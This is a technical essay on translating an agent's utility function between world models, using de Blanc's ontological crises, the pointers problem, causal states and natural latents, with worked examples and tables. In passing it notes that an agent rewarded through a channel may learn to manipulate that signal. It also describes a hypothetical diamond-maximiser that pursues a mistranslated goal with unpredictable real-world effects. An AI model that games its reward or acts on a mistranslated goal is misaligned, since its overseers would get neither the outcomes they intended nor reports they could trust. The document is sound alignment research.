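# Minimal predictive states and natural latents as targets for translating utility functions between world models

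## What has to be carried from one world model to another

A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. An agent that maximises expected utility also needs a world model, a probability model of its environment, to work out how likely each state is under each action. The utility function refers to states and objects in that model, so if the agent later finds a better model, its old utility function may refer to things that the new one lacks. If it does, the agent cannot plan until it has a translation, a rule that restates its goal in the new model's terms. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a model and its set of states.

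Two models that predict the same data often allow more than one translation of a utility function between them, and different translations can lead the agent to pursue different things. Minimal predictive states and natural latents are two candidates that might remove this ambiguity. Each is a mathematical object that, when it exists, good predictors of the same data must have in common, so a goal stated in terms of it would mean the same thing in both models. However, people's actual goals may not be expressible in those terms.

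### Goals written in a model's terms

World models contain two kinds of variables. An observable is a variable whose value the agent can receive as data, such as a thermometer reading. A latent variable is one the agent can only infer, such as the infection behind a fever. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes how current machine-learning systems handle the gap between the two. A system compresses a history of observations and actions into an internal state and learns how that state changes with each further action. It can always compute the internal state from the history, but the latent variable may stay uncertain forever. For example, a doctor's file determines the doctor's estimate of the infection, but that estimate may be wrong.

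An agent could avoid ontological crises by valuing only its own inputs. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel, and the set of possible inputs stays the same however often the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want changes in the environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. He therefore defines utility over the states of the model, which means that the utility function has to be translated when the model changes.

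His illustration is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which reduces to a goal about the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it may find no atoms to apply the goal to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats such crises as part of a wider problem, which is that models at different levels of detail do not match and may contradict one another. Describing the valued thing in words does not solve this problem. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers an agent that first learns a model and then searches it for the variable that fits a description, such as "John Smith" and his health. The description may match nothing in the model, so it amounts to a prior assumption about the environment.

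An agent in this position may keep acting. *Ontology identification*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary agent built to maximise diamond, which its designers have defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent can only consider hypotheses in which the world is made of classical atoms. When it encounters evidence for quantum physics, the simplest explanation left to it is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, with unpredictable effects on the real world. It seems sensible to redefine "carbon atom" as a nucleus with six protons, but the article reports no known general formula for finding such repairs. Even with this one, someone must still decide whether carbon-14, which has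 two extra neutrons, counts.

### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc offers a formula for a small class of models, but warns that it is ad hoc and intractable for large ones. His models have finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent emits a motor symbol (its action), the model moves to a new hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends only on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. The motor and sensor symbols belong to the agent's body, and De Blanc keeps them the same in both models.

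The translation runs backwards, from new states to old. De Blanc looks for a map φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U′(new) = Σ φ(old | new) · U(old)

He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling states does not change the result. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from their labels, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. Since isomorphisms can be inverted, he introduces a second map from old states to new, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then searches for the pair of maps that comes closest to an isomorphism.

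Closeness has two parts. The first concerns how states change. If φ carries a distribution over new states to the old model, the old model predicts the effect of action x, and φ⁻¹ carries the result back, the outcome should approximate what the new model predicts directly. So φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new, and the same must hold in the other direction. The second part concerns the sensor matrices. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. (These conditions follow de Blanc's prose, because the formula printed in the paper applies both maps to the sensor matrices, whose dimensions do not allow it.) He measures each gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as one approximates the other less well. A hill-climbing program then starts from random maps and adjusts them to lower the total.

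De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The program found several local optima, and the table below shows the best map from ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a goal that he did not try.

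| New cell | Old cells it maps to | Utility, goal at the right end | Utility, goal at the old second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the translation gives the sensible answer, which is to stand at the right end. That goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If the agent had instead wanted to be in the second cell, the same translation would leave it half-satisfied by the middle of the corridor, a compromise that nothing in its old goal called for.

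Matching can also fail to single out one map. Suppose an old model has two hidden states, a and b, and a new one has hidden states c and d. In both models, the only action leaves the state unchanged, and every state produces the same sensor symbol. One map sends c to a and d to b, and another sends c to b and d to a. Both reproduce the dynamics and the sensor readings perfectly, so both have a total divergence of zero. If the old utility was 1 in a and 0 in b, the agent wants c under the first map and d under the second. More data cannot break the tie, and de Blanc's rule against using labels forbids choosing by the states' names.

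Even more maps can tie if a new fair coin flip picks the hidden state at every step in both models. φ can then send c to a with any probability p, and d to a with probability 1 − p, and the total is still zero as long as the return map has the same symmetrical form. The translated utilities are p for c and 1 − p for d, so prediction matching permits a preference of any strength for either state, or indifference between them.

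Kosoy (2019) encountered the same obstacle in learning theory, in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. In her example, two hypotheses predict the same observations but different rewards. Their best policies differ, and the agent cannot determine by experiment which one to follow.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates between its own world models, but a machine meant to serve a person has to translate between the person's model and its own. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult. Wentworth models the person as an ideal Bayesian who maximises expected utility over a network of causes and effects. Most variables in the network are latent, meaning that the person does not observe them directly. People care about trees, cars and other people, but their eyes detect only light. They also care about the actual values of these variables,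 not just their own estimates. For example, someone whose friend is missing wants the friend to be alive and happy, and merely believing this would not satisfy that desire.

The problem is then to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to define "correspond". There may be no such function. Wentworth's standard example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The happiness of ghosts is a variable in that person's model, but it refers to nothing outside the model, and Wentworth calls talk of such values "actually being satisfied" a type error. Other latent variables, such as the happiness of strangers on another continent, do have counterparts, but the person will never have enough data to determine their values. A helper that plans with the person's model may predict poorly,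 but if it plans with its own better model, the variables the person cares about may be undefined.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, distinguishes this mismatch of ontologies from related problems, such as the difficulty of inferring values from behaviour, and traces it to two uses of latent variables. A modeller may add a latent variable only because it makes the model shorter or faster, then come to treat it as a further fact about the world and to value it. Demski's example is depression, which people speak of as a single hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. A helper that tracked every symptom but had no variable for depression would still need to know what would count as curing it. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and would like an agent to fail gracefully when there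 is none, rather than adopt the best of the bad ones.

### A shared object to translate through

Wentworth's essay also suggests the start of a solution. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could recognise it, because examining one tree gives information about others. This predictive power does not depend on whose model is used. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical question. Two agents assign the same probabilities to the same observables, but their latent variables may differ in any way that still explains how the observables are related. When can the first agent be certain that its latent variable is a function of the second agent's?

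The proposal under study generalises this. One first fixes the observables and decides what a model has to predict. From the old model, one constructs an object that every adequate predictor of that target shares, and rewrites the utility function so that it depends only on this object. One then constructs the same object from the new model and evaluates the utility function on it. The approach relies on theorems showing that such objects are unique up to isomorphism, which means that any two versions determine each other. Kosoy's solution to her own example is similar. She uses what she calls an instrumental reward function, which assigns rewards to states distinguished only by their observable consequences and is therefore defined in every ontology from the start.

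A statistic is anything one can compute from the data. It is sufficient for a target if it predicts the target as well as the full data do. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias three times and wants to predict the fourth flip. The number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds nothing. The complete record is also sufficient, but it contains more information than the prediction needs. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. The number of heads is minimal. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads give probabilities of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 that the fourth flip is heads, so merging any two counts would make the prediction less accurate.

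A partition divides a set into non-overlapping cells that together cover it. Grouping the eight possible records of three coin tosses by their number of heads gives cells of one, three, three and one. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* points out that every method of prediction partitions the possible histories, putting two in the same cell when it makes the same prediction from both. A utility function factors through a partition if it takes a single value on each cell.

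The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y. Wentworth and Lorell use it to test whether one variable is a function of another, and they take a small value to mean that it nearly is.

In the two-state case, the proposal removes the tie but discards a distinction the old utility function depends on. States a and b give the same predictions, so they fall into one cell, and so do c and d. This leaves only one way to map the first cell to the second. But the old utility function gave a and b different values, so it cannot be written as a function of the cell that contains them both. Kim notes the general point, well established in reinforcement learning, that a state good enough for predicting observations can still discard distinctions that affect reward.

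### The distant patient

Kosoy mentions Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will usually never see the result. A similar but simpler case can be worked through by calculation.

A patient in a distant country has either recovered (V = 1) or not (V = 0), and the observer initially thinks the two are equally likely. Early on, the observer receives one message reporting the outcome, which is correct with probability 0.9. Everything the observer sees afterwards is local weather, independent of V and of the message. The observer's utility equals V. V is a latent variable, and the message and the weather are observables.

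If the message reports a recovery, the observer's probability for V = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the expected utility rises with it. Uncertainty about V falls from 1 bit to H(V|message) ≈ 0.47 bits and stays there, because later weather doesn't change the probability. V was relevant to predicting the message, but once the message has arrived, V makes no difference to any forecast. The smallest summary that predicts the weather therefore omits both V and the message, and the observer's utility function does not factor through that summary.

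Someone else could describe the same data with a model that has no patient. In this model, a fair coin flip determines what the message reports, and the weather follows as before. Both models give every possible sequence of observations the same probability, so an observer who switched to the second would predict equally well but would have no variable left to define the utility on.

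## Building the smallest state that predicts a process

An agent that uses a minimal sufficient statistic to translate a utility function between world models needs a way to construct the statistic and a guarantee that the other model would yield the same one. Statisticians first worked out how to do both for samples, and physicists later extended the methods to sequences of observations.

R. A. Fisher introduced sufficiency in 1922. A summary of a sample is sufficient if it keeps all of the sample's information about an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin. Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé added the requirement of minimality in 1950, along with a test that puts two samples in the same class if the ratio of their probabilities is the same for every value of the parameter. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the records HHT and THH both have probability p²(1 − p), so their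 ratio is always 1 and they are in the same class. HHT and HTT have the ratio p/(1 − p), which changes with p, so they are in different classes. The test therefore groups the records by their number of heads, which is the minimal statistic in the earlier coin example.

In 1989, the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young grouped the histories of a process (a random sequence of observations) by the probabilities they give to possible futures. This amounts to Lehmann and Scheffé's test with the future in place of the parameter. If the ratio P(h | f) / P(h′ | f) for two finite histories h and h′ is the same for every future f of some length, then by Bayes' theorem P(f | h) and P(f | h′) are proportional across those futures. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so the two sets are equal.

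Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the resulting classes are sufficient, minimal and unique. Their theorems cover discrete-time processes that have a countable set of possible symbols and are stationary, meaning that their probabilities do not change over time. They also assume that the observer knows those probabilities exactly and predicts only from the past of the sequence.

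### Causal states

Two histories are equivalent if they give every future the same probability:

h ~ h′ if and only if P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every future

The causal states are the classes of this relation. One can build them in stages. The first stage groups together all histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The second splits any group whose members give different probabilities for the next two symbols, the third does the same for the next three, and so on. The causal states are the limit of this sequence of partitions. They are "causal" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another.

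One small example from *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) is the golden mean process, which emits 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. From state A, it emits a 1 and stays in A or emits a 0 and moves to state B, each with probability 1/2. From B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The process gets its name from the number of allowed sequences of each length (2 for length one, then 3, 5, 8 and so on), because the ratio of successive counts approaches the golden mean.

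An observer who sees only the symbols can recover both states. After a history ending in 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a history ending in 0, the next symbol is always 1. The last symbol fixes the probabilities of everything that follows, so looking further ahead doesn't split the histories any further. A is therefore the set of histories ending in 1, and B is the set ending in 0. From A, the process moves to B half the time, and from B it always returns to A on the next step, so it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. The entropy of the causal state is about 0.92 bits. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this the statistical complexity of the process and interpret it as the average amount of memory of the past stored in the process.

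The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them on each symbol make up the ε-machine of the process. An ε-machine is always unifilar, which means that the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. To see why, take two histories in the same causal state and suppose that each is followed by a 1. Both histories have the same probability of being followed by a 1, and the same probability of being followed by a 1 and then any future f. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the probability of f after the 1, so this is also the same for both, and the extended histories are in the same causal state. An observer who knows the causal state can therefore update it with each new symbol and forget the history.

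### Why the minimal state is unique

The causal state is sufficient because all the histories in it give the same predictions. Minimality follows from what Shalizi and Crutchfield call the refinement lemma. Any other partition of the histories that predicts just as well must refine the causal partition, meaning that each of its cells lies inside a single causal state.

In the golden mean process, a predictor that puts A and B in one cell assigns probability 2/3 to a 1, and its uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.92 bits. A predictor that keeps them apart has 1 bit of uncertainty in A and none in B, an average of 0.67 bits. In general, a cell that overlaps two causal states gives worse predictions than the causal states do, because the entropy of a mixture of different distributions is always greater than the average of their separate entropies.

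Causal states are minimal. Any other sufficient statistic of the history groups histories into cells, and each cell lies within a single causal state, so the causal state is a function of that statistic. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable itself, so no sufficient statistic requires less memory than the causal states.

Suppose there is another minimal sufficient statistic. Its partition refines the causal partition because the statistic is sufficient. The statistic is also minimal, so it can be computed from the causal state, which means that the causal partition refines its partition too. Two partitions that refine each other are the same, so the two statistics can differ only in how their cells are labelled. The theorem does allow them to differ on histories that have probability zero, but this does not matter to an agent that maximises expected utility, because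 those histories contribute nothing to the expectation.

Two objects can be isomorphic in several ways, so knowing that an isomorphism exists is not enough to fix a translation. In the earlier example, the hidden states a and b matched c and d in two ways, and the agent's goal depended on which match it chose. Causal states remove that choice because a translation between two models of the same process must send each causal state to one with the same distribution over futures. No two causal states in the same model share a distribution, so each has exactly one possible match in the other model.

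This argument relies on both models using the same observables. A process that alternates forever between 0 and 1 has two causal states, one that predicts a 0 next and one that predicts a 1. If both agents mean the same thing by "0", only one way of matching their states preserves the predictions. If each agent has its own labels for the symbols and neither knows how they correspond, the match is ambiguous again, because swapping 0 with 1 and one state with the other leaves the process unchanged. The method therefore needs the observables to be matched by other means, such as de Blanc's assumption that the agent's sensors stay the same.

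### A distinction that the merger loses

Another model of the golden mean process might also track whether the current run of 1s has an odd or even length, which splits A into two states, Odd and Even. From either state, the model emits a 0 with probability 1/2 and moves to B, or emits a 1 with probability 1/2 and switches to the other state. From B, it always emits a 1 and moves to Odd. In the long run, it spends 4/9 of its time in Odd, 2/9 in Even and 1/3 in B. It predicts exactly as well as the ε-machine but needs more memory on every measure in the table.

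| Measure of memory | Causal states | States that also track parity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 2 | 3 |
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Min-entropy (bits), from the likeliest state alone | 0.58 | 1.17 |

Loomis and Crutchfield (2018), in *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes*, proved that the ε-machine minimises every Rényi entropy among finite unifilar models. This family of entropies includes all three measures above (the first as the logarithm of the number of states). Splitting a state divides its probability among more states, which can raise these entropies but never lower them. Two agents who measured memory with different Rényi entropies would therefore choose the same minimal model.

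They also proved that an agent can obtain the ε-machine from any finite unifilar model by merging the states that predict the same futures, so it does not have to examine infinitely many histories. In the parity model, Odd and Even give the same probabilities for the next symbol. A 0 sends both to B, and a 1 sends each to the other, so their predictions for all later symbols also match. The agent therefore merges them back into A.

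Suppose that a utility function pays 1 for each step the process spends in an odd run and 0 otherwise. It takes both values within A, so it does not factor through the causal states. The agent could instead give A the average utility, which is 2/3 because the process spends two-thirds of its time in A in odd runs. This preserves the long-run average of 4/9 per step. However, if the agent could stop the process and collect the utility of the current state, it would do best to stop during an odd run under the original utility function, whereas all runs would be equally good under the averaged one.

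The observer could never check the latent variable in the example of the patient in the distant country, but anyone who has seen the last 0 can work out the parity by counting the 1s since then. The causal state still drops this distinction because it makes no difference to what comes next. In the extreme case of independent coin flips, all histories give the same predictions, so there is only one causal state, and every utility function that factors through it is constant. Such a function cannot express a preference about whether the last flip was heads.

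Other redundant states cannot be identified from the data. One of Loomis and Crutchfield's models of a biased coin has two states that make the same predictions about future flips. One outcome leaves the model in its current state, and the other switches it to the other state. An observer who starts without knowing the state can track every switch and still never learn which state the model is in. In *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010) classify models partly by whether observations eventually reveal the state, and note that unnecessary states can interfere with this. The parity model is a milder case because its redundant states only delay the observer. Someone who arrives in the middle of a run must wait for a 0 to learn the parity, but needs only one symbol to learn the causal state.

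*Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) describes an observing agent as one that builds the ε-machine of its environment. Two such agents watching the same process would have nothing to translate. The translation problem arises for agents whose models contain more than the ε-machine, and whose utility functions may depend on the extra part.

### States made of predictions

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, has a closely related construction. In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed describing a system's state by a list of predictions instead of hidden variables. Each entry in their predictive state representation is the probability of a test, a possible sequence of future observations (given a sequence of actions, if the system takes any).

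The predictions for a process form a table with a row for every history and a column for every test, where each cell holds the probability of that test after that history. The causal states are the distinct rows. Often a few columns determine all the others by fixed linear formulas, so the agent needs to store only the current row's entries in those columns. In the golden mean process, one number is enough: p, the probability that the next symbol is 1. It is 1/2 in state A and 1 in state B. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1 − p, and the probability that the next two are both 1 is p/2. Every other test has a similar formula.

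*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) treats predictive state representations, Kosoy's instrumental states and causal states as versions of one construction, and extends the minimality result to systems that respond to actions. If a model's state contains no information about the future beyond what the past provides, merging the states that behave identically always produces the same minimal model, up to isomorphism. An agent that stores predictions would therefore draw the same distinctions as one that stores classes of histories.

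### When no minimal statistic exists

In statistics more generally, a minimal sufficient statistic may not exist. Lehmann and Scheffé's method constructs one for families of distributions that all have densities relative to a common measure, which covers most textbook cases. In 1957, T. S. Pitcher published counterexamples outside that class.

A minimal sufficient statistic does not always exist. A simple counterexample uses a set M of positive numbers that is too irregular to be assigned a probability. The observation is a positive or negative number. For each x in M, one hypothesis makes x and −x equally likely. For each positive x outside M, one hypothesis makes the observation certain to be x and another makes it certain to be −x. A sufficient statistic can ignore the sign for any particular x in M, because the only hypothesis that allows x makes both signs equally likely. A minimal statistic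 would have to ignore the sign for every x in M and keep it for all other numbers. Using such a statistic to recover the probability of a positive sign would amount to measuring M, which is impossible. Any sufficient statistic can therefore be reduced further by ignoring the sign for more numbers in M.

The processes that Shalizi and Crutchfield study do not have this problem. With countably many symbols, the rule that takes each history to its distribution over futures is a valid statistic and is minimal. Shalizi and Crutchfield expected many of their results to carry over to continuous-valued observations and continuous time, though the mathematics would be harder.

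### Smaller models that an observer cannot track

The ε-machine is minimal among models whose state an observer can update from the data. Without that requirement, a model can be smaller. One example is a process with two hidden states, C and D. From C, it always emits a 1, then stays in C or moves to D, each with probability 1/2. From D, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to C, each with probability 1/2.

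After seeing a 0, the observer knows the process is in C. Each consecutive 1 after that makes D more likely. The probability of D is 1/2 after one 1, 2/3 after two, 3/4 after three, and n/(n + 1) after n. The next symbol is 0 with half that probability, so the forecasts are 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. These forecasts all differ, so each run length is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many. The hidden states are equally likely, so generating the process takes 1 bit of memory, but predicting it takes about 2.71 bits.

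*Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) states the general rule that generating a process never takes more memory than predicting it. However, an observer may not know which state the smaller, generative model is in. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) notes that even an infinitely long past may not determine the state of a model that is not unifilar. *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) makes a related objection to using such models for prediction, because specifying their states takes more information than the symbols provide. In the example, someone who wanted the process to be in D could use the causal state to calculate the probability of D, but not to find out whether the process was in D.

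Small generators also lack the uniqueness that makes causal states attractive for translation. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* reports that the generator with the lowest entropy can differ from the one with the fewest states, so agents that measure memory differently might choose different models. *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories* (2024) adds that the minimum memory is known only for selected cases and that there is no systematic way to find it.

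### Quantum and generalised models

A quantum system can store the state of an ordinary process in less memory than any classical predictor. It does this by using overlapping quantum states, which no measurement can tell apart with certainty. In one example from Loomis and Crutchfield, a process moves between four states, numbered 1 to 4, and each symbol names the state the process has just entered. At every step it stays put with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves from 1 or 2 to either 3 or 4, or from 3 or 4 to either 1 or 2, with probability 1/4 for each destination. The four causal states are equally likely, so storing the current one classically takes 2 bits. A quantum model stores it in a single qubit, a two-dimensional system, with an entropy of 1 bit.

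This compression can erase preferences that the causal states preserve. Suppose an observer knows only that the process is in state 1 or 2, with equal probability. Each of the four symbols is then equally likely to come next. The same is true if the process is equally likely to be in state 3 or 4. In either case, the next symbol reveals the state, so the two situations give identical forecasts for the whole future. The quantum model represents both situations with the same memory state. But a utility function that assigns 1 to states 1 and 2 and 0 to states 3 and 4 has an expected value of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. This function factors through the causal states, yet an agent that kept only the quantum state could not calculate its expected value.

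There may also be no single smallest quantum model. For a similar process with three states, Loomis and Crutchfield compare a quantum model with two dimensions and an entropy of 1 bit to one with three dimensions and an entropy of about 0.61 bits. They prove that no model in the class they consider, which uses only pure quantum states, is smallest on every measure. An agent would have to decide which measure of memory to minimise before it could choose a target for its translation.

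Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, compare all these models by converting them into generalised hidden Markov models. These are linear models that can contain negative numbers where an ordinary model has probabilities, as long as every observable sequence still gets a valid probability. The smallest such model has as many dimensions as there are linearly independent columns in the table of histories and tests. The four-state process above needs only three, because rows 1 and 2 have the same sum as rows 3 and 4. A quantum model needs at least the square root of the number of dimensions in the smallest generalised model. Riechers and Elliott give one process that reaches this lower bound, with two quantum dimensions in place of four classical states, and another for which a quantum model is no smaller than a classical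 one.

The smallest model is not automatically unique, because its coordinates depend on the histories and tests used to construct it. Putting the symbols in a fixed order and following a set procedure produces a standard version. That version is enough to check whether two models generate the same process, but it would be a poor basis for values. A utility function that attached a number to each coordinate could change its meaning when someone reordered the symbols.

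## Finding latent variables that any adequate model must contain

Causal states are minimal among the summaries that an observer can compute from the past. But world models often contain latent variables that nobody can compute from the data. If an agent's goal refers to such a variable, the agent needs to know whether the variable has a counterpart in a better model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under certain assumptions, a latent variable is guaranteed to have a counterpart if and only if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. They use the term "natural latent" for a variable that meets both.

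If the old utility function U depends only on a natural latent, it can be translated automatically. The translated function is U′(m) = U(g(m)), where g recovers the natural latent from the new model's latent variable m.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose the data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of flips of the same coin. A latent variable M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known. The coin's bias is a mediator, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The size of any failure is the mediation error:

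ε_med = I(X₁; X₂ | M)

This is a mutual information, the average number of bits that someone who knows M would still learn about X₂ from X₁. For more than two observables, Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to one in which the observables are independent given M. With two observables, this divergence equals the mutual information above.

A variable R is redundant if each observable determines it without help from the other. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which one can read off any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle. There is one redundancy error for each observable, equal to the uncertainty that remains about R:

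ε₁ = H(R | X₁) and ε₂ = H(R | X₂)

Mediation and redundancy are each easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both is harder. The complete data always mediate, because nothing remains to be learned once they are known, and a constant is always redundant, because it contains no information to recover. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly satisfies both conditions. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

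### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) compares a mediator to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Information can pass between them only through the pipe, so any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

In the exact case, a redundant variable R must be a function of any mediator M. R is redundant if one can calculate it from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and M is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. So for any fixed value of M, the value of R calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. But these are the same value, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. R therefore takes a single value for each value of M.

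*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem using mutual information, and in those terms it is easy to see how errors add up. Someone who knows M lacks H(R|M) bits about R. Learning X₁ would supply all but ε₁ of them. Since X₂ contains all but ε₂ bits of R, X₁ must also reveal at least H(R|M) − ε₁ − ε₂ bits about X₂. Mediation limits that amount to ε_med, so:

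H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂

If the right-hand side is ε bits, the best guess of R from M is wrong with probability at most ε/2.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines every redundant variable, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other. Both are functions of X₁, so the data also fix which of their values correspond, namely those produced by the same observations. The hidden states in the earlier two-state example were tied because no observation distinguished them, which cannot happen here.

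Let X₁ be the past of a process and X₂ its future. If an exact natural latent exists, it is equivalent to the causal state, because each determines the other. The causal state is a function of the past that mediates between past and future, so it determines any exact natural latent. The natural latent is also a function of the past that mediates between the two, so it is a sufficient statistic for predicting the future and determines the causal state.

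Often no latent variable has to appear in every adequate model. In the golden mean process, a future that begins with 0 shows that the process was in state A, but a future that begins with 1 leaves A and B equally likely. The next symbol is a 1 two-thirds of the time, so on average the future leaves 0.67 of the original 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the causal state. Another model could use the next symbol as its latent variable. This symbol mediates exactly between past and future, since it fixes the probabilities of everything after it. It does not determine whether the process is in A or B, though an agent with a record of the past could still work that out.

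### The translation guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem applies to an old model and a new one that divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observables. The latent variable in each model must mediate between X₁ and X₂. The old latent variable is a function of every new latent variable that meets these conditions if and only if the old one is natural.

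The "if" half follows from minimality, because the new latent variable is a mediator and every mediator determines a natural latent. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the new model could use X₁ as its latent variable. X₁ is a mediator because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, and X₂ is a mediator by the same argument. An old latent variable that is a function of every possible mediator must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem already assumes that the old latent variable mediates, so it is a natural latent.

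This second half is a worst-case result. An agent may never adopt a model as odd as one that uses half of its data as its latent variable. If a valued variable fails the redundancy condition, the model the agent switches to is no longer guaranteed to contain that variable, but it may still contain it. The pair of models with and without a distant patient shows that the variable can also be missing.

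The mediation assumption also excludes some ordinary models. For example, the new model might explain the dependence between X₁ and X₂ by letting X₁ influence X₂ directly, with no common cause. X₁ and X₂ then remain dependent given the model's latent variables, and the theorem does not apply until the agent adds enough of X₁ to those variables to account for the connection. The theorem also requires exact agreement on predictions and assumes the observables are already chosen, so small disagreements and the choice of observables need separate treatment.

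### When a natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are random 20-bit strings that share their first ten bits and are otherwise independent, the shared ten bits are an exact natural latent.

Ordinary measurement noise rules out an exact natural latent. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, a function of X₁ and a function of X₂ that always agree must both be constant, and a constant mediates between X₁ and X₂ only if they are independent. Nearly all the interesting cases are therefore approximate.

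Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example of the theorem. Carol starts out believing that every bias of a coin is equally likely, then flips it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, which shows whether most of those flips were heads. The first batch determines the median, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Counting that error twice gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty about the median given the bias. Since the first batch's redundancy error is zero, adding the two errors separately gives a bound of 0.058 bits.

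The median is not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. Someone who knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads would still learn a lot about the second batch from the exact number of heads in the first. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would give a better mediator, but more coins would have a bias near a rounding boundary, so the rounded estimates from the two batches would differ more often.

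Whether a variable is redundant also depends on how the data are grouped. A single roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant across 1,000 separate rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables, since each half gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias.

### Several reports about the patient

The same test applies to V, the recovery of the patient in the distant country. Each message is again correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. V mediates exactly in every row of the table, so it can fail only the redundancy condition. The last column is the sum of the two redundancy errors, which bounds how much uncertainty about V can remain given another model's mediator.

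| Observables | Uncertainty about V given the first (bits) | Given the second (bits) | Bound for any other mediator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message; later weather | 0.47 | 1 | None below the original 1 |
| Two separate messages | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Two batches of nine messages | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

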